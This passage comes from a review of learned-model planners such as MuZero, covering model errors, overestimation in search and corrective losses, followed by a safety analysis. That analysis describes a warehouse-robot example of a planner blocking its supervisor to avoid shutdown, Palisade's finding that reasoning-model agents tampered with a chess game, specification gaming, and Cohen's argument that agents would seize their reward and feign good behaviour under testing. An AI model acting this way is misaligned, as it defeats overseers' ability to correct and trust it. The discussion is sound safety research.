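Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, proposed a looser condition: each policy in Π must have the same value in the model as in the environment. Many models can satisfy this even when Π contains every policy, because a model can treat irrelevant details, such as the background of an image, in any way. If the condition holds for every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on how far a model is from meeting this condition.

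But the guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing from Π. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and in each the program can stay or switch. Staying in A gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in B gives 2, and switching gives 0. The discount γ is 0.9. The program's current policy always goes to A and stays there, which has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 from A and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from B.

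A model trained on this policy's games learns that staying in A gives a reward of 1 and that switching from B leads to A. It predicts the current policy's values exactly, so it is value equivalent for that policy. But it has no data on staying in B. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0 there. From A, switching to B and staying there is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, but the model values it at 0. The planner therefore stays in A and never collects the data that would correct the model.

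The error could also go the other way. If staying in B really paid 0 and the model predicted 2, the planner would give up 10 for an expected 18 and get nothing. During training, the program would record the true reward and could learn from it. Training therefore tends to correct overestimates, while underestimates can last indefinitely. Neither is corrected after training stops.

### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

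He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's models have this problem. They trained 30 MuZero programs on Cart Pole, in which the program balances a pole on a cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a real state, they took a sequence of actions and added up the discounted rewards the environment gave. They compared this total with the total the model predicted for the same actions. The comparison doesn't use MuZero's value network, so it tests only the learned dynamics and rewards.

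For the policy that had produced the training data, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with their length. The longest sequences were five steps in Breakout and ten in the other two tasks, the same lengths to which the models were unrolled in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for their own policies.

He and colleagues then listed every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to play them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three tasks and throughout training.

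They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the program's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the better policies learned later, much like the model in the two-state example. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn visibly different rewards.

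He and colleagues tested how these errors affect planning by running MCTS with the learned model and with the true one. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model, and ran each search with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning with the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true model did. It did not improve on the policy network in Breakout.

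Besides saving time, the policy prior therefore keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate, because the prior resembles the policy that produced the data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model's error along the lines the search followed was smaller with the prior than without it.

This test is harder on the model than MuZero's normal search, because random play leads it through sequences that the policy would rarely choose, and the model predicts those worst. With the value network in place, as in ordinary use, MuZero's planning clearly outperformed its policy network throughout training in all three environments. He et al. also caution that their conclusions may not extend to programs trained with extra losses, such as EfficientZero.

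### How much of MuZero's strength comes from search

If the model is reliable only near the current policy, search should help mainly by improving that policy a little at a time. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that planning is most useful during learning. Their eight tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and simulated control of a cheetah, a humanoid and a two-link pendulum (Acrobot).

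One version of MuZero searched deeply during training, both to choose its moves and to produce its training targets, but played its test games straight from the policy network. It reached 90.3% of the full program's score, compared with 46.7% for the version that looked only one step ahead. Deep search in training added about 44 percentage points, and search at play time about 10. These figures are approximate because they are differences between medians over very different tasks. Search at play time made little difference in most tasks but was crucial in Acrobot and Go.

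Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search tree during training and then tested the policy network without search. The limit made little difference in most tasks, and a depth of two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Unlimited depth helped overall in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but hurt in Minipacman. Choosing actions by PUCT deep in the tree, instead of drawing them from the policy, mattered only in Go.

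Longer searches at play time brought no general benefit either. With 625 simulations per move, the median score across seven tasks (excluding Go) was 4.7 points lower than with the usual 50 or fewer. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator improved on the usual score by only about 2 points at the median. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled with 625 simulations in the simulator, but part of this gain may come from information that the screen does not show.

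Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular tasks do not require much planning, which would also explain why a perfect model helped only a little. Their results therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which a program must find a long plan that its policy does not already favor.

### Why a planner picks overestimates

A planner that chooses the highest estimate tends to choose an estimate that is too high, even if the model has no general bias. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0. The model's estimate for each has an independent error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but all ten are below zero only once in 1,024 cases. The average of the highest one is

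E[max] = ∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The action that looks best is therefore overrated by about 1.5. With 100 actions the figure is about 2.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2, so considering more options makes the problem worse.

This does no harm when all the actions are equally good. But if one of the ten has a true value of 1 and the others 0, the planner picks the good action only about a third of the time.

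The planner also tends to favor actions whose value estimates have larger errors. Suppose nine familiar actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one unfamiliar action has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If all ten are worth 0, the planner picks the unfamiliar action about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose at random, and overrates it by about 0.9 when it does. He and colleagues found that MuZero's models have larger errors for less likely actions. A policy prior that gives the unfamiliar action a low probability offsets much of this effect.

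MCTS averages many evaluations, which reduces error when the individual errors are independent. But a network returns the same wrong number each time it evaluates the same state, and PUCT gives more simulations to actions with high estimated values. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) note in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the values in the tree converge to those of the best policy in the learned model. Where the model is inaccurate, that policy can be arbitrarily bad in the real environment.

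Hamrick and colleagues saw a severe case of this when they replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines all actions equally and ignores the policy prior. Scores fell sharply with any amount of search. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations evaluate each action once. Picking the action with the highest value was then much worse than playing directly from the policy network.

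The collapse also happened with the true simulator, so the errors must have come from the value network, which had rarely trained on states reached by unlikely actions. Strong Go programs search under exact rules, and people have still beaten them by steering them into unusual positions.

Unfamiliar environments have a similar effect. Hamrick and colleagues trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. Search with the true simulator helped more, but its scores leveled off far below those of a program trained directly on the new mazes, then began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

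### Decoding what the search imagines

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined the latent states in MuZero's search. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, along with a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. They applied the dynamics function up to 20 times in a row and compared each decoded state with the actual board or screen.

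In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps and became blurry by step 20. The decoded Atari screens degraded faster, starting with small moving objects such as ghosts and balls. They stayed close to the real screens for only about five steps, which is how far the model is unrolled in training. The decoder also did worse on positions from early in training, which the final network no longer encountered. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning partly makes up for these errors, but very large search trees can still weaken play.

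In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even for states encoded directly from the real screen. The program still scored 359 points, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball's position. So a missing object in a decoded image doesn't prove that the latent state has lost it. Guei and colleagues trained their decoder together with the model, whereas EfficientZero's developers trained theirs on frozen models. Joint training pushed the latent states to keep visual detail, so it probably made the models look better than ordinary ones.

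### Search that tracks its own uncertainty

A planner could avoid many of these errors if it knew which predictions rest on little data. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, to distinguish it from chance, which remains however much data a program has. Oren and colleagues modified MCTS to carry an estimate of it through the tree. Each search simulation sends back a variance as well as a value:

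variance(s, a) = variance of the reward estimate + γ² · variance of the next state's value

Suppose a predicted reward has a variance of 0.04, the value of the next state has a variance of 0.05, and there is no discount. The total variance is 0.09, which gives a standard deviation σ of 0.3. Adding the variances assumes that the errors are independent. If they may be related, the method can add the standard deviations instead, which gives an upper limit on σ of about 0.42.

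The search then replaces Q in PUCT with Q + β · σ. Suppose one action has Q = 0.6 and σ = 0.3, and another has Q = 0.5 and σ = 0.05. With β = 1, the scores are 0.90 and 0.55, so the search favors the uncertain action, which helps exploration. With β = −1, they are 0.30 and 0.45, so the search favors the more certain one. For exploration, Oren and colleagues also train a separate policy prior, because the ordinary one would steer the search back toward familiar actions.

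They tested the exploring version in two settings where rewards are very rare. One was writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where a program earns a reward only if it passes every test. The harder of the two tasks has a known solution of six memory addresses, each with 16 possible values, so a blind search would have to cover about 16 million sequences. AlphaZero with the new search found correct programs with far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero. It did best when it estimated novelty from the program's effect on its input and output rather than from the complete state.

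The other test was Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of left and right moves leads to the reward, and the steps along the way carry a small penalty. On a 50×50 grid, random moves would succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. With the new search, both AlphaZero and MuZero learned the task, and they needed fewer interactions than a version that used uncertainty to choose actions but did not carry it through the search. The ordinary programs could not solve the task in a reasonable time.

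These experiments show that the method helps a program explore, but not that it protects the program from its model's errors, because Oren and colleagues did not test the cautious version they proposed, which uses a negative β. The mathematics is also less complete for MuZero, whose predicted states become less certain with each step. Oren and colleagues describe a way to account for this but left it out of their MuZero experiments. The method also depends on the uncertainty estimates, since a state wrongly counted as familiar gets no correction.

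### Correcting the loss

Some errors come from the training loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) call a loss calibrated if minimizing it cannot lead to a wrong model when a correct one is available. They prove that the type of loss MuZero uses is not calibrated when the model samples its predictions.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The loss compares the value of a state drawn from the model with the value of the state that really followed. If the model gives the good state probability q, the average squared difference is

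L(q) = 0.1 · q + 0.9 · (1 − q)

The correct model, with q = 0.9, has a loss of 0.18, while a model that always predicts the good state has a loss of 0.10. Training therefore moves toward the second model, and the action looks worth 1 instead of 0.9. This happens because the loss includes the model's own variance, q(1 − q), as well as its errors. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several model samples and subtract it. The loss is then (q − 0.9)² + 0.09, which is smallest at the correct value.

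The value function has a separate problem. When the model draws the bad state but the good one occurs, the loss pulls the bad state's value toward 1. If the draws are independent, both states end up with a value of 0.9, so the planner can no longer distinguish them. Subtracting the variance does not reliably solve this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function with an ordinary loss on each state's own results. The example does not apply directly to Stochastic MuZero, because its model is trained with the code for the outcome that actually occurred instead of an independent draw.

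Voelcker and colleagues tested the corrected loss on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, and it predicted values best except where the environment was almost deterministic. They also tested it on seven tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog. With a MuZero-style loss, the correction clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. A deterministic model did best overall on the humanoid tasks, but random models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator has no randomness. The researchers suggest that random models make it harder for the value function to exploit model errors.

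Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under standard continuity assumptions, a deterministic latent model can predict correct one-step values in a random environment. Those predictions are enough to evaluate a given policy, but a planner whose next action depends on the outcome, as with the bear in the box, must still represent the separate outcomes.

### When predicting costs is enough

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, showed that MuZero-style learning provably works in this setting. The state changes linearly with random noise, the controller sees only noisy measurements, and the cost is quadratic in the state and control inputs. Their method learns a latent state and its dynamics mainly by predicting costs. After T steps of data, its average cost exceeds the best possible by an amount proportional to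 1/T.

The proof assumes that the system is stable, that the control inputs can influence every part of the state, and that the measurements and costs reveal enough about it. The data also come from random control inputs, which push the system in every direction. MuZero learns mostly from data its current policy generates, so the guarantee does not cover the blind spots that He and colleagues measured.

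Tian and colleagues also found that a model can predict the next cost perfectly and still be useless for planning. Suppose an object stays where it is unless pushed, and the cost is its squared distance from a target at (0, 0). Rotating the coordinates around the target doesn't change that distance, so a one-step loss does not penalize a dynamics function that rotates its output by 90 degrees. The model then places an unpushed object at (1, 0) at (0, 1) and still predicts the correct cost of 1. If the controller now pushes the object by (−1, 0), the real object reaches the target and the cost is 0, but the model adds the push to the rotated position, gets (−1, 1), and predicts a cost of 2.

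MuZero avoids this by training on several steps in a row, so that the output of one step has to work as the input for the next. Tian and colleagues train on a single step to keep the mathematics manageable, then fit a matrix that aligns the predicted next states with the encoded ones. This resembles EfficientZero's consistency loss. Their method still needs more data than standard techniques that learn to predict the measurements, because it learns from a single cost at each step rather than a whole vector of measurements.

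## Which assumptions kept classical engines safe

The model errors described in the previous section lost MuZero points in a game but did no other harm. Classical engines also misjudged positions for decades without endangering anyone. One possible explanation is that their assumptions of exact rules, no chance, a short list of moves and no hidden information protected people, and that each later system gave up one of these safeguards. The rival explanation is that engines were harmless because their scope was narrow. Scope here means everything a planner's actions, model and objective can reach or refer to, which for a chess engine is limited to the board.

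The history of game programs mostly supports the scope explanation. But some of the classical assumptions helped keep the scope narrow or let people check what a program was doing, so losing them could matter once a planner works outside a game.

### Three meanings of "safe"

For a program like Stockfish, "safe" can mean several things:

- It is contained. Its choices have no effects outside the game, apart from using electricity and processor time.
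- It is checkable. Anyone who knows the rules can verify that it follows them.
- It is non-adversarial. It can't raise its score by resisting or misleading the people who run it.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat, for example, is checkable and non-adversarial, but it is not contained because it heats a house.

Checking whether a move is legal is easy in chess because the rules cover everything a player may do. *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* prints a chess game that ChatGPT generated and notes that most chess analysis programs won't load it because it contains illegal moves. On move 18, Black's bishop goes from a7 to e7, two squares that do not share a diagonal. Any program that knows the rules can catch this mistake, but no such program exists for business advice or medical plans.

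Even in chess, the rules only determine whether a move is legal, and it is much harder to verify that a move is good unless the position has few enough pieces to look up in a precomputed table. When an engine examines millions of positions per second, a complete explanation of its choice would be too long for a person to follow.

None of these properties prevents misuse. A player can cheat by secretly consulting an engine during a tournament, even when the engine works as its developers intended.

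### What happened when programs gave up each assumption

Programs have now given up every one of the classical assumptions. The table applies the three meanings of "safe" to five of them:

| Program | What it did without | Contained | Checkable | Non-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon | A single outcome for each move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepStack | A full view of the position | Yes | Partly | Yes |
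| MuZero | Exact rules inside the search | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sampled MuZero | A complete list of actions | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| EfficientZero | Billions of frames of practice | Yes | Partly | Yes |

These entries are judgments based on how the programs work, not test results. GNU Backgammon has to deal with dice rolls but can respond only by choosing how to move its checkers. DeepStack bluffed professional poker players over tens of thousands of hands, as the rules of poker allow, but its developers could see its cards and the probabilities it gave to each action.

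MuZero's search can try illegal moves deep in the tree, but the move it finally plays is legal. People can therefore check its moves but not the lines of play behind them, which is why the table lists "partly". Sampled MuZero controlled simulated bodies and EfficientZero played games on simulated consoles, so their mistakes also had no effect outside the computer.

This record shows that a program can lose any one of the assumptions and remain contained and non-adversarial. It doesn't show that the assumptions are irrelevant to safety, because all five programs kept a narrow scope, which may have been enough to keep them safe. The record is also not evidence of what happens when a program gives up several assumptions and its narrow scope at the same time.

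### How narrow scope protects

AlphaZero's scope in chess was narrow in three ways. It could act only by choosing chess moves. It searched only chess positions, which contain no operators, computers or power supplies. Its objective was the result of the game, which depended only on the moves.

A planner can cause an outside effect deliberately only if it has an action that can cause the effect, a model that predicts it, and an objective that improves because of it. An accident requires only the action, so a robot arm can knock over a cup that its model doesn't represent.

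Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point per parcel and can sort 100 parcels in a shift. There is a 10% chance that a supervisor will walk over at the start of the shift and switch it off. The robot could block the aisle with a cart, which would keep the supervisor away but take as long as sorting two parcels.

If the robot's model covers only parcels, leaving the aisle open is worth 100 points and blocking it is worth 98, so the planner leaves it open. If the model also predicts the supervisor's visit, leaving the aisle open is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and blocking it is still worth 98, so the planner blocks it. The planner's available actions and objective are the same in both cases, and nobody programmed it to resist being switched off.

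Taking away the cart would solve the problem by narrowing the robot's actions. Changing the objective could also work. If interrupted shifts don't count, the two options are worth 100 and 98 again. But a robot scored this way could gain by provoking the supervisor during a bad shift to keep it from counting. Narrowing an objective is therefore less simple than removing an action.

AlphaZero had none of the three ingredients. None of its moves affected its operators, its simulator did not represent them, and its training games ended only under the rules of the game or at a fixed length. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make a similar distinction in a position paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of tasks. Deep learning has already surpassed human performance in some narrow domains, and they are concerned that a general system could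 learn goals that extend beyond the situations it trained on. A chess program's objective can't extend in this way, because it has no meaning away from the board.

### Palisade's chess experiment

In a 2025 study, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI systems, told language-model agents to beat Stockfish at chess. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands on a computer. These agents could make moves and also affect the computer environment that hosted the game.

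According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of trying to win by playing chess, although nobody had suggested this to them. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

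The game still had exact rules, no chance, a short list of moves and nothing hidden. These conditions offered no protection, because the agents could act on the program that ran the game, and the instruction to win referred to something they could alter. AlphaZero's result followed directly from its moves, so it had no separate record of the game to change.

This is not a clean test of scope, because language models differ from chess engines in many other ways. Wide scope was also not sufficient by itself, since the older models had the same access and mostly did not tamper with the game unless they got the hint. The opponent was far too strong to beat fairly. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* points out, Palisade's design puts honesty in conflict with success, so its rates do not measure how often models would cheat when nothing pushes them to.

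Later work suggests that the behavior is common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in reasoning models from all the leading AI companies, meaning that the models satisfied the literal goal in a way its author did not intend. Models did this much more after reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding success, and more when they reasoned for longer. Standard countermeasures applied during use reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

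Longer reasoning loosely resembles a longer search, since both let a system consider more ways to reach its goal. A chess engine that searches longer only considers more sequences of chess moves, but an agent with access to a computer can also find ways around the task. The researchers could not see how the companies had trained the models, so they could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or whether this style of reasoning leads to exploits more generally.

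In 2026, AI laboratories also reported that some of their agents had reached outside systems during evaluations, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. These were language-model agents, not descendants of MuZero.

### What each change weakens

Exact rules guaranteed that a search would stay within the game. AlphaZero's chess simulator could return only chess positions because it could not represent anything else. A learned model doesn't guarantee this. For example, MuZero's latent state can hold anything that helps its predictions. In Atari, MuZero's only input is the game's screen, so its latent state has little besides the game to represent.

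The warehouse robot would probably see through a camera. If rewards stop whenever the supervisor arrives, a model that represents the supervisor predicts rewards better, so training favors it. The model would tend to leave out the color of the walls. What a learned model represents therefore depends on what the program observes and what affects its reward, and it can include people even if the developers never meant it to. This is an inference from the training loss, and the experiments with MuZero have not tested it.

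Learned models are also harder to inspect. A developer can read a simulator's code to see what it represents, but a latent state is a list of numbers. If a decoder shows no supervisor, the model may still represent one, because decoders can miss things, as Guei and colleagues' decoder missed the ball in Breakout.

Chance makes play a little harder to check, because a bad result may be bad luck, and hidden information makes it harder still. In the betting game from the section on Student of Games, the bettor should bluff with a third of its weak hands. No single bluff is right or wrong, so an observer has to estimate how often the bettor bluffs. After 100 weak hands, the standard error of this estimate is about 4.7 percentage points, too large to reliably tell a rate of 33% from one of 40%. Developers can avoid this problem only if the program stores its probabilities in a form they can read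 directly.

Planning with hidden information also rewards concealment, because a good poker strategy must not give away the player's cards. The methods behind DeepStack and Student of Games let a program hide information from an opponent, but they don't give it a reason to hide information from its operators. That reason would have to come from an objective that the operators could frustrate, as the supervisor does in the warehouse. A planner with both the ability to conceal and such an objective would be more worrying than one with only one of them.

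In chess, the list of legal moves excludes everything a player must not do. Continuous actions are suited to controlling machines that move, such as robots, and limits on those actions don't give the same protection. A robot's arm can hit someone while every joint stays within its permitted range. Checking such a planner requires predicting the physical consequences of its actions, which is much harder than checking legality. Sampled MuZero also draws new candidate actions in every search, so it may act differently when the same situation recurs, which makes failures harder to reproduce.

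Developers have to train a program in a simulator if it needs too much data to learn on a real machine. This keeps its early mistakes off the real machine, though nobody designed it as a safety measure. At ten actions per second, a real machine would need almost 16 years to gather as much experience as MuZero used for one Atari game. EfficientZero's 100,000 actions would take less than three hours, which makes it possible to train directly on the real machine. The untrained program's mistakes then happen there too, including those it makes by deliberately trying unpromising actions.

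### Tool AI and its critics

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on making advanced AI safe. He argued that developers could avoid much of the danger of advanced AI by building tools instead of agents. Both use their data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with the likely results and the alternatives, and a person decides what to do. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument.

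Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one without driving anywhere. He also listed Rybka, a chess engine. Because a tool has no instruction to maximize anything in the world, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users. Nearly all existing software could run this way, so he thought people should also assume by default that AGI would.

Many people use chess engines only as tools for analyzing positions, but this can't be what made the engines safe. AlphaZero played millions of games of chess against itself without a person approving each move, and DeepStack played directly against poker professionals. Both ran as agents and did no harm outside their games. In a game program, the difference between a tool and an agent can be one line of code, which either prints the best move or plays it.

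Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied the same year that calling a system a "tool" hides most of the difficulty. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of positions. Users of a much more capable system would often have to take its advice on trust. If the developers tried to fix this by scoring explanations, the program would choose what to tell people according to the effect on them. A score for accurate beliefs would reward different statements from a score for good outcomes. With a score for good outcomes, a false statement could score highest if it led people to the outcome that the program rated best.

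Karnofsky's proposal limits a program's actions to messages. This is a strong limit when a message can only name a chess move, but a message that contains a business plan or the design of a medicine can lead to anything its readers are able to do. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies mainly to general systems, which were also the ones Karnofsky wanted to make safe.

Karnofsky considered the objection that a program may have to act to gather data. He answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed and could recommend collecting more. This works well for Stockfish, whose search needs no data about the world beyond the position and the rules. It is harder for a planner that learns its model, because such models are least accurate for actions the program rarely takes, and only trying those actions can correct them. Training on stored data, as one version of MuZero does, comes closer to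 Karnofsky's tool but leaves these errors in place. Replacing exact rules with a learned model therefore gives developers a reason to let the program act.

Karnofsky and his critics also disagreed about what people would choose to build. Yudkowsky pointed out that much software already acts without asking, such as stability control in cars and programs that trade stocks. A commenter on Karnofsky's argument similarly argued that people will entrust more to agents because they are faster and more capable. Karnofsky thought that anyone who released an advanced agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that research on safe objectives would not reach such a person anyway. The Palisade study and the 2026 incidents both involved agents, so the critics were right at least that developers would build them.

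### Search inside a model and effects outside it

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each, and output the best. A control process follows a single path through the world, and every decision affects what comes later. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which may steer by fixed formulas without searching through options.

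A chess program is a control process during a game, because it can't take moves back, but it uses a selection process to choose each move. Demski notes that the best known way to build powerful controllers is to put a search inside them. We judge the search by how well it finds good options in its model and the controller by what happens in the real environment.

With exact rules, these two standards nearly coincide in chess, because a line that wins in the simulator also wins on the board if the opponent plays the predicted replies. A learned model can make them diverge. A commenter on Demski's post observed that if the model doesn't match the world, a system may fail to optimize anything in its environment, even though it is searching for good plans internally. Model errors can therefore make a planner less effective at causing harm on purpose but more likely to cause it by accident.

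The missile is also evidence against the idea that search is what makes a system dangerous. It may do no search, yet it is far more dangerous than Stockfish, which searches hundreds of millions of positions per second, because only the missile can affect the physical world. However, a narrow controller like the missile does one predictable job, while a search can find plans its developers did not foresee. Search matters more as the set of available actions grows, which fits the results of the Palisade experiment.

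### Planners with long horizons

Steven Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* describes how an AGI built as a model-based reinforcement learning agent could cause a catastrophic accident. Such an agent uses a learned model to plan toward whatever its learned value function rates highly. The reward may fail to capture what people want. The value function may also come to differ from the reward, for instance because the agent credits a success to the wrong cause or finds a way to manipulate the reward signal. Developers may add further rewards, such as one for curiosity, to make the agent more capable, and these move its objective further from what people intended.

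MuZero has a learned model, a learned value function and a search, and it has caused no accident of this kind, so the design alone is not enough to cause one. Byrnes is concerned with a much more general agent, whose model could cover people and the agent itself, but some of the problems he lists don't need such generality. Oren and colleagues gave a MuZero-style search a bonus for uncertain outcomes because ordinary programs never found the reward in Deep Sea. This bonus is harmless in a grid, but a machine with the same bonus would favor actions whose effects it could not predict.

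The most restrictive policy proposal comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They focus on long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. An advanced system that maximizes its reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they may at some point withhold it. The warehouse robot has the same incentive on a small scale. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

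Taken literally, the definition comes close to covering a chess engine, which prefers the moves it expects to win a game dozens of moves later. MuZero's horizon in Atari is shorter, because with a discount of 0.997 per action and about 15 actions per second, a reward one minute away counts for only about 7% of its value. But the proposal would ban only agents capable enough to escape human control, and even a game program that plays very well can't do that.

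Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. His argument assumes an agent that can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that gathers information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. The agent must also be unable to rule out that tampering with its source of reward would bring it high reward. Experimenting with tampering must not have too large a downside, and the agent must have some way to succeed. Cohen argues that such an agent would take control of its reward and then try to prevent anyone from interfering. The risk of interference never reaches zero, so the agent could always gain by using more resources to reduce that risk.

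Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* aims to show that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is greater than 35%. It builds on his earlier paper, which argues from six assumptions that humanity would not survive a sufficiently advanced agent that pursues a long-term goal in an environment it does not know beforehand. The environment of a classical engine such as Stockfish is completely known, while MuZero has to learn its environment from experience. MuZero therefore meets one more of the assumptions than Stockfish does, but it can't form hypotheses about anything beyond the game, and none of its actions could affect how it receives its reward.

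Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. In the interview, Cohen considered testing whether an agent tries to escape from a fake environment. He expects this to work only until the agent recognizes the test, since it would then benefit from behaving well until its release. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would not show that the method works on stronger ones. This argument does not apply to game programs, because developers can check their moves against the rules whether or not the programs can tell a test from a real match.

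Critics could object that such a ban would also stop useful systems, and Cohen accepted in the interview that it sometimes would. The title of a 2025 paper, *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, suggests a different criterion. But sequence length does not separate harmless systems from dangerous ones either, since AlphaZero made billions of moves without human approval. Any such rule would also have to consider what the actions can affect.

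Cohen has also proposed a design that allows a capable agent a broad model of the world but deliberately narrows its actions and objective. The agent works in a sealed room with one person and is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It may model how its answers would affect the rest of the world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen acknowledges that such an agent could not interact quickly with the economy, which would make it inconvenient for some uses.

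## How close learned-model planners have come to the open world

Open-world planning means planning in a setting whose states, actions and outcomes nobody has listed in advance. The narrow scope of game-playing programs protected people, so it matters how far planners with learned models have moved beyond games. The table covers the six systems from the earlier sections. Its first five columns show what each system can handle, and the last three show what it still needs.

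| System | Chance | Unlistable actions | Hidden information | Learned model in the search | Small data | Given reward | Fixed action types | Episodes that restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MuZero | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Sampled MuZero | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| EfficientZero | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
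| EfficientZero V2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Student of Games | Yes, with known odds | No | Yes | No | No | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| LAMIR | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Needed | Needed | Needed |

No system in the table handles both chance and actions too numerous to list, as a car must when it can steer at any angle on an icy road. None combines hidden information with such actions or with learning from little data. Student of Games handles chance and hidden information together, but it gets the odds from a simulator. LAMIR learns its model, but it used the real rules to deal the public card in Leduc poker. So none of the six systems both learns the odds of chance events and plans soundly against an opponent with private information.

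The last three columns are the same in every row because all six kept the assumptions about who sets the goal, what kinds of action exist and whether the program can start over.

### DreamerV3 and training inside the model

DreamerV3 already handles random outcomes, continuous actions and small amounts of data with a single design, though EfficientZero V2 outscored it on most small-data tasks. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. They also report that it beat MuZero on Atari with 200 million frames per game, using a fraction of the computation.

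Its model has a memory h and a code z for the current situation:

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- zₜ drawn from q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- ẑₜ drawn from p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The memory depends on the previous memory, code and action. While the program learns from stored games, the encoder q samples a code for the real observation xₜ, and the predictor p learns to predict that code without the observation. When the program simulates the future, it has no observations, so it samples codes from p. Stochastic MuZero's encoder and outcome probabilities have much the same roles.

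Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 also trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from h and z. Hafner and colleagues tested which losses mattered by preventing either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the learned representations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss.

The program learns its policy from imagined play. Starting from a stored moment, the model and the policy together produce 16 imagined steps, and a value network estimates the rewards after that. The target for each step is

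Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

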